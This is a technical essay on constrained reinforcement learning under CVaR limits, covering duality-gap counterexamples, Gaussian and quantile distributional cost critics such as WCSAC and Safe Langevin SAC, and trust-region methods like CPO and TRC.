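*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for limits on expected cost if rewards and costs per step are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within the limits (Slater's condition). This holds even though the expected return over several steps is not a concave function of the policy.

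The proof relies on the best objective being a convex function of the limit. If one policy is best under a limit d₁ and another under d₂, choosing between them at random before each episode gives an expected objective and an expected cost that are weighted averages of the two policies' values. The best objective under the averaged limit is therefore at least as good as the average of the two best objectives, as convexity requires. A convex curve has a straight line through each point that never rises above the curve. The slope of that line at d, with its sign reversed, is the λ that closes the gap. Slater's condition keeps the line from being vertical.

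A policy that uses a single coin toss to choose between two other policies has to store the result. Paternain and colleagues avoid the need for memory by using the occupation measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and cost are linear in this measure, and the average of two occupation measures is always the occupation measure of some memoryless policy.

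That replacement preserves means but not CVaR. Suppose an episode has two steps, moving costs 1, staying costs 0, and the agent knows which step it is in. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between moving twice and never moving, the total cost is 2 or 0. If it tosses a fresh coin at each step, the occupation measure is the same, but half the episodes have a total cost of 1. With ε = 0.5, CVaR is 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

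The theorem holds approximately for neural networks. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within some total error in every state, the occupation measure is off by at most that error divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 could grow to 0.1. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the search for the right multipliers, but this conclusion does not hold for CVaR limits.

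### CVaR under a coin toss

CVaR is convex when two costs are averaged within each episode, as when an investor puts half the money into each of two portfolios. It is concave when a coin toss decides which of the two costs is incurred, so choosing between two policies by coin toss gives a CVaR at least as high as the weighted average of their CVaRs. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, call the first case an outcome mixture and the second a probabilistic mixture.

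The reason, which Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, state for a wider class of risk measures, follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed ν, H is an expected value, so it mixes linearly. If the coin selects policy A with probability w and otherwise B, then

CVaR(mixture) = min over ν of [ w·H(A, ν) + (1 − w)·H(B, ν) ] ≥ w·CVaR(A) + (1 − w)·CVaR(B).

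On the left, one threshold has to serve both policies. On the right, each policy has its own best threshold.

When CVaR is the objective, this concavity means that randomizing between two policies can't beat the better of the two, because a concave function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint. When CVaR is a constraint, randomizing can still help, but the convexity argument of Paternain and colleagues no longer works.

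### A one-step example with a gap

Let ε = 0.1 and d = 3. Action A has an objective of 0. Its cost is 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 5. Action B has an objective of 1 and its cost is always 1, so its CVaR is 1. The agent picks A with probability w and B otherwise, so the expected objective is 1 − w.

The worst tenth of episodes contains all those that cost 10, which have probability 0.05w. As long as w is at most 18/19, episodes that cost 1 fill the rest, and

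CVaR = (10 × 0.05w + 1 × (0.1 − 0.05w))/0.1 = 1 + 4.5w.

This meets the limit up to w = 4/9, so the constrained optimum is 5/9, or about 0.556.

The penalized objective is 1 − w + λ(CVaR − 3). It is concave in w, so its minimum is either 1 − 2λ, at w = 0, or 2λ, at w = 1. The smaller of these is largest at λ = 1/4, which gives a dual value of 1/2 and a duality gap of 1/18.

The dual value is exactly the optimal value of a relaxed problem that applies the limit to the average of the two CVaRs. That average is 1 + 4w, which allows w = 1/2. The true CVaR at w = 1/2 is 3.25.

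This affects algorithms that solve the penalized problem completely before each change of λ. When λ is below 1/4, they choose A, which exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises. When λ is above 1/4, they choose B, which is 2 under the limit, so λ falls. Over time they choose each about half the time. If the limit were on expected cost, picking one of the resulting policies at random for each episode would satisfy it. Here, that random choice gives a CVaR of 3.25, which violates the limit.

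Blier-Wong and colleagues show that a side payment can remove the extra risk of a fair coin toss. In this example, adding 0.5 to the cost when the coin selects A and subtracting 0.5 when it selects B lowers the CVaR from 3.25 to 3. Both actions then have a VaR of 0.5, so the same threshold is optimal for both. Two banks could arrange such a payment, but a robot can't transfer damage from one episode to another.

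### Fixing the threshold closes the gap

With ν fixed at 1, H is 5.5 for A and 1 for B, and for a mixture it is 1 + 4.5w at every w. The constraint is now linear, and the penalized objective is

1 − w + λ(4.5w − 2).

At λ = 2/9 the terms in w cancel and the value is 5/9, which equals the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. Every w gives this same value, including w = 1, which violates the limit. λ therefore doesn't identify the policy, and the solver still has to choose a w that satisfies the limit.

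The same argument covers whole episodes on the augmented state, where fixing ν reduces the CVaR constraint to a limit on expected cost. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues then applies if costs are bounded and some policy has H strictly below d at that ν. The remaining difficulty is finding ν.

| ν | H for A | H for B | Largest w allowed | Best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none | – |
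| 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | none | – |
| 0.9 | 5.45 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The result depends on the order in which ν and λ are chosen. Choosing ν before λ gives 5/9. In the Lagrangian of Chow and colleagues, ν can depend on λ, so A can be assessed at ν = 0 and B at ν = 1, and the result drops to 1/2.

Since ν is a single number, a user could train at several fixed thresholds and keep the best policy whose H is at most d. This takes one full training run per threshold.

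### A saddle point that is only local

The point w = 4/9, ν = 1, λ = 2/9 is a local saddle point of the full Lagrangian. H equals d there, so changing λ does not change the Lagrangian. With λ held at 2/9, the Lagrangian is at least 5/9 for every w up to 18/19 and every ν, because H is at least 1 + 4.5w in that range. But at w = 1 and ν = 0 the Lagrangian is (2/9) × 2 = 4/9, so the saddle point is not global.

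This agrees with the convergence theorems of Chow and colleagues, which guarantee convergence only to a local saddle point. A gradient method could therefore converge to the constrained optimum even though a global solver would choose A instead.

A learner can also get stuck near A in this example. When w exceeds 18/19, the VaR is 0 and the CVaR is 10 − 5w, which falls as w rises. A learner that starts with λ = 0 first moves towards A, because A has the better objective. If w passes 18/19 before the penalty takes effect and ν then follows the VaR, increasing λ pushes the policy closer to A. The multiplier keeps growing and the policy keeps violating the limit, although B satisfies it easily. This does not happen with ν fixed at 1, because H then rises with w throughout.

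### The duality theorem of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues object that Chow and colleagues, among others, show no "meaningful relation" between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian relaxation. The objection is right about the global optimum, and the A/B example shows that equality does not hold in general. But it is too harsh as a blanket statement, because the dual value is always a valid bound and a local saddle point gives a locally optimal policy.

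Their own theorem gives conditions under which optimizing over the thresholds, then the multipliers and then the policy yields the exact constrained optimum. For fixed thresholds, they apply the result of Paternain and colleagues, which requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition. They also assume that the optimal threshold lies in a convex set with more than one point, and that Slater's condition holds throughout this set. With a neural network, the gap from the optimum is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ.

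Slater's condition at the optimal threshold is enough to satisfy the second assumption, because a policy strictly within the limit at one threshold stays within it at nearby ones. But the existence of a policy with CVaR below d doesn't guarantee that condition. If the best policy's cost is always exactly d, it meets the limit only at threshold d. At that threshold, H is at least d for every policy, so no policy is strictly within the limit.

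Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the set of suitable thresholds is unknown in practice, and suggest searching from a reasonable initial guess. The exact theorem describes a nested search, which their algorithm only approximates. It solves the policy problem approximately, then takes one gradient step in the thresholds and one in the multipliers. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, which need not be the global optimum.

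The theorem also covers only the paper's per-step CVaR, not episode-level CVaR, and even per step there can be a duality gap when ν responds to λ. For example, an agent might always stay in one state and have two actions, an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe one with a reward and cost of 0. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the per-step CVaR, the agent may act unsafely 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.05. For any λ, one of the two pure actions maximizes the full Lagrangian. The unsafe action has a value of 1 − 0.5λ and the safe action has a value of 0.5λ, so the lowest upper bound on the reward is 0.5, at λ = 1, which is ten times the achievable reward.

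Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally. If "full" means that λ comes before both the policy and the threshold, this example shows that strong duality can fail.

### Tightening a cautious policy

Chow and colleagues' constrained policy ended up with a CVaR well below the limit. They remark that in such cases a linear combination of the constrained and risk-neutral policies can always match the limit at a lower expected cost, because the mean and CVaR are both convex.

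The conclusion is correct for a coin toss at the start of each episode because CVaR varies continuously with the probability of choosing the risk-neutral policy. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, CVaR goes from below the limit to above it, so it must equal the limit somewhere. The expected cost falls linearly along the way. In the A/B example, the correct probability is 4/9. Convexity would suggest that interpolating between the two CVaRs is safe, but this gives 1/2, which is too high.

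In the purchasing experiment, interpolating between the two policy-gradient results to reach the limit of 3 suggests using the risk-neutral policy in about 41% of episodes, which would lower the mean cost from 1.997 to about 1.66. But the published figures imply only that this mixture's CVaR is between about 3.0 and 4.2, so the right probability has to be estimated from simulated episodes of both policies.

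The argument doesn't extend to averaging the parameters of two networks, because neither the expected cost nor CVaR is linear or convex in those parameters. The coin must also be tossed again for every episode. If a manufacturer tossed it once per robot, some robots would always run the policy that exceeds the limit.

### Newer duality results

A duality gap can also appear in constrained reinforcement learning when the agent must prepare for the worst case over uncertain transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap vanishes once the model is certain. CVaR behaves similarly, since it is a worst case over reweightings and has no gap at ε = 1, where it equals the mean.

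Some claims of a zero duality gap need checking against the concavity of CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) derives strong duality for a program over occupation measures that includes an upper bound on CVaR. The paper treats the program as convex but describes CVaR as an infimum of linear functions. Such an infimum is concave, so an upper bound on it doesn't generally define a convex set.

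*Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) reports strong duality for a broad class of static problems, where a policy assigns a decision to each observed random outcome. It leaves dynamic problems to future work, so it doesn't establish strong duality for episode-level CVaR. Anyone applying it to a choice between a few discrete options should check its conditions against examples like those above.

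The closest positive result is in finance, where *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) proves strong duality for a CVaR limit on the loss at the end of the investment period, provided that some strategy is strictly within the limit. There, all minimizers of the Lagrangian at a given multiplier share the same investment strategy. In the A/B example, by contrast, A and B tie at λ = 1/4, and the best mixture is worse than both in the penalized problem. An investor who is too small to move prices can split capital between two strategies and average their losses in every scenario, and CVaR is convex in such averages. A robot choosing between two routes cannot average their losses this way.

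## Critics that learn the distribution of costs

Every method with a multiplier needs to estimate how far the current policy is from the limit. Estimating this from finished episodes is slow, because the total cost is unknown until an episode ends and, with ε = 0.05, only one episode in twenty lies in the tail. A distributional critic is a network that predicts the whole distribution of future cost from a state and an action, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. The learner can compute CVaR from the predicted distribution at every time step.

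### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the discounted cost from the moment the agent takes action a in state s. If the step costs c and leads to state s′, where the policy picks action a′, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c + γZ(s′, a′).

This is the distributional Bellman equation. Suppose γ = 1 and a step costs 1. With probability 0.9 the episode then ends, and with probability 0.1 the agent moves to state B, where the remaining cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Then Z is 11 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, so CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 6.

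The learner couldn't have computed the CVaR one step earlier from the CVaR of each next state. If B instead had a guaranteed cost of 10, its CVaR would still be 10, but the CVaR one step earlier would be 11. CVaR has no recursion of its own, so the critic has to learn the whole distribution of costs.

The learner can update its prediction for Z(s, a) after a single observed step. It sees c and s′, draws a′ from the policy, and moves the prediction towards the predicted distribution of c + γZ(s′, a′). Using one prediction as the target for another is called bootstrapping. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, cite a theorem by Bellemare and colleagues that the predictions converge to the true distributions for a fixed policy when γ is below 1. Each exact round of updates in all states multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted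 and true distributions by at most γ. The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions quantile by quantile. The guarantee does not automatically extend to a network that can represent only some distributions.

### WCSAC: a critic with a mean and a variance

WCSAC, the 2021 algorithm by Yang and colleagues, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is off-policy, meaning it learns about the current policy from data that earlier policies collected. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so each step can be used in many updates. It also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, which helps exploration.

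WCSAC treats Z(s, a) as normally distributed (Gaussian), so two networks suffice, one for the mean m and one for the variance v. The mean follows the usual recursion, m(s, a) = c + γE[m(s′, a′)]. The paper's recursion for the variance has five terms, but it simplifies to

v(s, a) = γ² · ( E[v(s′, a′)] + Var[m(s′, a′)] ).

The first part is the randomness that remains after the next step, and the second comes from not knowing which state that step will lead to. In the example above, B has mean 5 and variance 25, so the first part is 2.5, the second is 2.25, and the total variance is 4.75.

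To train the networks, WCSAC uses the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions. For single numbers this is

(m − m̄)² + (√v − √v̄)²,

where the bars mark the bootstrapped targets. The square roots cause a problem that the paper does not discuss. A replayed step contains only one next state, so v̄ is a noisy sample, and the loss fits √v to the average of √v̄. The square root of an average is larger than the average of the square roots, so the fitted variance comes out too low. Suppose an action ends the episode with a cost of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs nothing. The standard deviation is 9.95. The sampled variance targets are 9999 in one case out of a hundred and −1 in the rest. If the program replaces negative targets by 0, the fitted standard deviation is about 1.

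Given m and v, the CVaR of a normal distribution has a closed form:

CVaR = m + (φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε) · √v,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ gives its quantiles. The factor in front of √v is 0 at ε = 1, about 0.80 at ε = 0.5, 1.755 at ε = 0.1 and 2.67 at ε = 0.01.

The policy update then favours actions for which the reward value minus λ times this CVaR is high. The multiplier λ, called an adaptive safety weight in the paper, rises when the critic's CVaR is above d and falls when it is below. In a follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues usually give λ a larger learning rate than the networks, because a slow multiplier doesn't make the policy safe fast enough. Chow and colleagues' convergence proof instead requires λ to be updated most slowly. Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that WCSAC has no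 convergence proof.

The critic learns discounted costs, while users usually set the limit d on the undiscounted sum. The follow-up converts d by assuming that every step has the same cost. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. The paper states that this assumption is not strictly correct. For example, 25 consecutive unit costs have a discounted total of about 22 measured from the first of them, but only about 1 measured from 300 steps earlier.

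### The first experiments

StaticEnv is a simulated task where a robot must reach a goal on a flat map with a fixed hazardous area. Each step inside the area costs 1, an episode lasts at most 1000 steps, and the cost limit was 15. Yang and colleagues trained three agents per method for three million steps and tested each on 100 episodes. SAC-Lagrangian is the version with a limit on expected cost.

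| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost, but its worst tenth was far worse than that of the agent with no limit. Every version of WCSAC met its own CVaR limit, but only the version with ε = 0.1 brought the worst tenth below 15.

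I would not read too much into this as evidence for distributional critics, though.

The worst tenth of the ε = 0.1 agent's episodes accounts for its entire mean cost (a tenth of 14.3 is 1.43), so the other 90% had zero cost. A CVaR limit of 15 is then equivalent to an expected-cost limit of 1.5. The paper doesn't run SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 1.5, which would have shown whether learning the cost distribution helps. SAC-Lagrangian also seems to have trained badly, since WCSAC with ε = 0.9 had a higher return and a lower cost under a slightly stricter constraint. With three agents per method, a single bad one could account for the entire worst tenth of episodes.

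### Where the Gaussian formula fails

In the earlier example, where the cost is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, a critic that estimates the cost's mean and standard deviation exactly gives 1 and 9.95.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 100 | 10 |
| Gaussian formula | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| Distribution-free bound | 100 | 30.8 |

The Gaussian estimate is far too low at ε = 0.01 and nearly twice the true value at ε = 0.1, so no fixed safety margin can correct both errors. If the variance network has also learned a standard deviation of 1 instead of 9.95, the estimate at ε = 0.1 drops to about 2.8, which is dangerously low too.

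The last row is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have:

CVaR ≤ mean + √((1 − ε)/ε) · standard deviation.

The bound follows from the reweighting form of CVaR. For weights w between 0 and 1/ε with mean 1, E[wZ] − E[Z] is the covariance of w and Z, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. The variance of w is at most 1/ε − 1, so its standard deviation is at most √(1/ε − 1). A cost with two values reaches the bound if the higher one has probability exactly ε.

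A designer could replace the Gaussian factor in WCSAC with this one and get a limit that is safe for any cost distribution, as long as the mean and variance are right. At ε = 0.5 the limit would be only slightly stricter, because the factor rises from 0.80 to 1. At ε = 0.05 it rises from 2.06 to 4.36, and at ε = 0.01 from 2.67 to 9.95, which would make many harmless policies look unacceptable.

### Quantile critics

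A quantile critic predicts a list of quantiles instead of assuming a bell curve. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) describes the standard version, in which the network outputs M numbers, called atoms, each with probability 1/M. Each atom estimates the quantile at the middle of one of M equal slices of probability, so 25 atoms estimate the 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on up to the 98th percentile.

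For each atom θ at level τ, the loss on a sampled target z is τ(z − θ) if z is above the atom and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if it is below. At τ = 0.95, predicting too low is penalized nineteen times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, and the average loss is smallest when θ is the 95th percentile. At τ = 1 − ε, the average loss equals ε · (H(Z, θ) − E[Z]), where H is the function minimized in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so fitting that atom is the same problem as finding the threshold ν. The critic solves this problem for many tail fractions at once, separately in each state.

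CVaR is then the average of the atoms in the top ε. With 25 atoms and ε = 0.05, that is the top atom and a quarter of the next one. The error is tolerable for a smooth tail. For example, if the cost is exponentially distributed with mean 1, perfectly placed atoms give 3.69, while the true CVaR is 4.00. For the cost of 100 with probability 0.01, however, the top atom is at the 98th percentile, which is 0, so even a perfect critic gives a CVaR of 0 when the true value is 20. The critic needs more than 50 atoms for any of them to be nonzero, and 100 to give exactly 20.

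Kim and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from all the atoms instead of averaging the upper ones, then insert both statistics into the Gaussian formula. They use the result as a constraint in its own right inside a trust-region method, and acknowledge that this measure is not coherent.

### The second WCSAC: Gaussian against quantiles

The 2022 follow-up replaces the Gaussian critic with an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the level τ as an input and returns the corresponding quantile. To estimate CVaR, the learner draws random levels between 1 − ε and 1 and averages the resulting quantiles, so it can use as many samples from the tail as needed. During training, however, the levels are still spread evenly over 0 to 1, so an update that uses 32 of them has, on average, fewer than two in the tail at ε = 0.05.

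Yang and colleagues first compared the Gaussian and IQN critics on a toy task about spies. A spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Riskier missions bring more information but also leave more traces, which are the cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions and the total cost is close to normally distributed. Both critics kept CVaR at ε = 0.1 below the limit in this version. In the other, spies whose average reward is too low after five missions have to retire, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. Here the IQN critic met the limit at every ε tested, while the Gaussian critic met it only for ε from 0.7 to 1 and exceeded it by a growing margin as ε fell further.

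A badly learned mean or variance is a more likely cause of the critic's underestimate than the Gaussian shape, which is the paper's explanation. For a cost with two values, the Gaussian formula with ε = 0.1 is too low only if the higher value has a probability between about 4% and 25%. Here at least three quarters of spies reach the upper peak, because even a spy who takes no risk fails the check only 22.5% of the time. The Gaussian shape alone should therefore have made the critic too cautious.

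Results from the navigation tasks support the same conclusion. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a goal past hazards, and in CarButton, a car-like robot must press the right button among moving obstacles. The cost limit was 25 in both tasks, and each method had ten agents and 1000 test episodes.

| Method | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
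| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| IQN, ε = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Gaussian, ε = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| IQN, ε = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Policies trained with the IQN critic met the cost limit in all four cases, while those trained with the Gaussian critic never did. But at ε = 1 the Gaussian version uses only the mean, so the shape of the tail cannot explain why it failed there. Its multiplier quickly settled at a small value while the policy was still far over the limit, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm apparently treated the unsafe policy as safe. They suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting.

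Another possible explanation is that the IQN critic overestimates cost. It uses a Huber loss to make training smoother, which squares errors smaller than 1 and penalizes only larger ones linearly, as quantile regression requires. According to the paper, this can bias the learned distribution, but the size of the bias is left to future work. A small example suggests that it can be large. For a cost of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, a critic that minimizes this loss perfectly has a mean of 0.037 instead of 0.01, and a CVaR at ε = 0.05 of 0.36 instead of 0.2. For a narrow normal distribution, the critic underestimates the tail instead. Errors smaller than 1 matter in these tasks because they have unit costs and a converted limit of about 2.5. Some of the IQN agent's safety may therefore come from an accidental bias, and that safety comes with lower reward. In CarButton its reward is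 almost zero, compared with 21.4 for an agent with no limit.

Later tests of WCSAC gave mixed results. In the comparison by Yang, Jin and colleagues, it exceeded five of six limits. Kim and colleagues found that its costs hardly changed between ε = 0.25 and ε = 1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with five cost critics and a different approximation of risk on two navigation tasks, with a limit of 10. This version met the limit on one of four CVaR measures, with 8.7, and narrowly missed it on the others, with values from 10.6 to 11.9. It still had much lower tail costs than SAC-Lagrangian, whose values on the same measures were between 25 and 36.

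### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Keswani and colleagues keep the IQN cost critic and change two other parts. The first is the reward side, where they train three pairs of critics with random noise added to the updates (Langevin dynamics). The noise is meant to keep the critics different from each other and away from solutions that generalize poorly. It made the cost critic unstable, so they train that critic without it.

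The second change in Safe Langevin SAC is to adjust λ by the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes. WCSAC adjusts λ by the critic's own CVaR, so a critic that underestimates the tail also switches off the penalty. Using actual costs prevents this, but the policy update still multiplies λ by the critic's CVaR. If the critic predicts no disaster after any action, a larger λ does not make the policy favor safer actions. The measured CVaR also changes only when an episode ends, while λ changes at every step, so one bad batch of episodes can raise λ hundreds of times before the measurement is updated.

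Keswani and colleagues tested the methods on ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, ε = 0.5 and five agents per method. Safe Langevin SAC had a mean cost below 25 on all ten tasks and the lowest mean cost on seven, including a tie with WCSAC at zero. Among the methods within the limit, it had the highest return on four of the six speed-limited running and swimming tasks but on none of the four navigation tasks. In PointGoal, for example, it had a return of 11.0 at a mean cost of 16.9, while plain SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 15.0 at a mean cost of 20.0.

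The results table gives only mean costs, although the constraint is on CVaR. For non-negative costs, CVaR at ε = 0.5 is at most twice the mean, so the means are enough to confirm that the five agents taken together met the limit on seven tasks, but not to determine whether they met it on the other three. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1 collisions or similar events per episode, every method stayed above the limit. The paper attributes this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

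Its main guarantee bounds the critic's error:

|true CVaR − critic's CVaR| ≤ δ/√ε,

where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. At ε = 0.05 the CVaR error can be about 4.5 times δ. To use the bound, one would lower the limit by δ/√ε, but δ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Keswani and colleagues therefore leave the limit as it is and argue that δ is small because the training loss falls to a low level.

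A low training loss is weak evidence that a critic has learned the tail accurately. For the cost of 100 with probability 0.01, a perfect critic has an average quantile loss of 0.495, and a critic that predicts 0 at every level has a loss of 0.5. The second critic's loss is only 1% higher, although its δ is 10 and its error in CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 100. Bootstrapping makes the evidence weaker still, because the targets come from the critic itself, so its predictions can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

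Another theorem shows that if a policy's CVaR is at most the limit d, its cost exceeds d with probability at most 0.37ε. (In the theorem's original notation, ε is the confidence level.) It assumes that costs beyond the VaR follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard smooth model of tails. Costs concentrated at a few values can break the bound. If an episode costs 20 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0, CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 16, so the policy meets a limit of 16, but its cost exceeds that limit with probability 0.04, or 0.8ε.

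### How a critic misses the tail

Bootstrapping can erase a rare cost as estimates are passed back to earlier states. Suppose one episode in ten passes through state A, where a cost of 100 follows with probability 0.1. A critic with 25 atoms represents this cost at A with its top two atoms. One step before the agent might enter A, the cost has a probability of only 0.01, and no atom is at a high enough quantile to represent it. The agent then learns to be careful in A but has no reason to avoid entering it.

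Targets that use more observed steps reduce this dependence on earlier predictions. Kim and colleagues add up the observed costs of n steps, use the critic's prediction for the rest, and mix the results for all n. A parameter sets how much weight longer stretches get. Because the data come from older policies, Kim and colleagues reweight each stretch by how likely the current policy is to choose the same actions. In PointGoal, more weight on long stretches led to fewer violations of the limit but also a lower score, which they attribute to noisier targets.

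A replay buffer may not contain a rare event. A buffer of a million steps, the size that Keswani and colleagues use, holds 1000 episodes of 1000 steps. If one episode in a thousand has a crash, the buffer has a 37% chance of containing no crashes. If it contains exactly one, a batch of 256 steps includes it about once in 3900 updates. The buffer also overrepresents states that older policies visited. The follow-up to WCSAC acknowledges that it averages the constraint over these stored states instead of starting states, which changes what the limit applies to.

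Policy optimization then makes underestimates worse because it favors actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a CVaR of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 8.5 on average, and a policy that minimizes cost will choose the action with that estimate. SAC guards against the same problem for rewards by training two critics and using the lower value. The equivalent for costs would be to use the higher of two values, but WCSAC and Safe Langevin SAC each have only one cost critic. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) attributes unstable multipliers in off-policy methods to inaccurate cost estimates and proposes a conservative distributional critic.

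While training continues, the agent will eventually try the underestimated action, incur the cost and correct the estimate. This may take thousands of episodes if the cost is rare. An overestimate can last even longer, because the agent avoids the action and collects no data about it. One example is a maze task that McCarthy and colleagues adapted from earlier work by adding costs to its paths. With a limit of 5 and ε = 0.05, the agent can take a short path that costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, or a long path that always costs 4. Only the long path meets the limit. Six of ten WCSAC agents found the long path when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, but only three did when it appeared in 10%. McCarthy and colleagues think the critic overestimated the cost of the long path.

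### Randomness and ignorance

A wide predicted cost distribution can result from randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) or from training the critic on too little data (epistemic uncertainty). CVaR measures only aleatoric uncertainty, which more data does not reduce. A single distributional critic also does not indicate how accurate its quantile estimates are.

McCarthy and colleagues separate the randomness of the environment from uncertainty in the critics' estimates by training several quantile critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Differences between the quantile levels of one critic reflect the randomness, and differences between critics at the same level reflect the uncertainty. If five critics estimate the 95th percentile as 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. McCarthy and colleagues subtract a multiple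 of that deviation to encourage exploration. Adding it would be the cautious choice when checking a limit.

Disagreement among the five critics is useful only where something makes their predictions differ. They all learn from the same buffer, so if it contains no crashes, they may all predict almost no chance of a crash.

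## Trust-region steps under a CVaR limit

A multiplier rises only after the policy exceeds the limit, and the policy then takes many updates to respond. Trust-region methods instead choose each update so that the new policy should meet the limit immediately. They keep each policy change small because data from the old policy can be used to predict the new policy's costs only while the two behave similarly.

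The standard trust-region method for expected-cost limits is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), the expected future cost after action a in state s minus the policy's average future cost from s. CPO predicts the mean cost of a new policy as

(mean cost of the old policy) + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A(s, a)],

with states from the old policy's visits and actions from the new policy. The prediction is inexact because the new policy will also visit different states. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is at most δ, the error is at most

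√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)² · (the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state, ignoring its sign).

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying the largest advantage is 1400, so the bound is usually far too loose to be a useful numerical estimate. But the largest advantage also shrinks as the policy change gets smaller, so halving a step cuts the bound to about a quarter of its previous value.

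Each update maximizes the predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most d and a divergence of at most δ. CPO approximates reward and cost by linear functions and the divergence by a quadratic one. The resulting problem is small and can be solved exactly. Solving it recomputes the weight on cost at every update, so the weight can't lag behind or overshoot as a gradually adjusted multiplier can.

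### How TRC predicts CVaR

CVaR is not an expected sum of per-step costs, so CPO's prediction doesn't apply to it directly. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, get around this by assuming that the cost return is normally distributed, which reduces CVaR to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. One critic learns the mean future cost V and another learns the mean squared future cost S. Squaring "cost now plus discounted cost later" gives the second critic its recursion:

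S(s) = E[c² + 2γc · V(s′) + γ²S(s′)].

If m is the predicted mean of the new policy's cost and q the predicted mean of its square, the predicted CVaR is

m + k√(q − m²),

where k is the Gaussian factor from the previous section, about 1.65 at the ε of 0.125 that Kim and Oh use. They prove that the new policy's CVaR is at most this prediction plus a correction proportional to the largest change in action probabilities in any state. The algorithm then drops the correction, because keeping it would force tiny steps, and relies on the trust region to keep it small. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, the update only lowers the predicted CVaR.

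The theorem therefore bounds the Gaussian expression, which equals the true CVaR only if costs are normally distributed, and the algorithm doesn't enforce that bound.

Dropping the correction is also riskier here than in CPO. Part of the correction is a fixed constant times the policy change, so it remains as large as the effect the update is meant to predict, however small the trust region. This part compensates for an interaction between earlier and later costs that q omits. If an episode has already accumulated a cost of 10, one more unit raises the squared total from 100 to 121, but q adds only the square of the new unit, which is 1.

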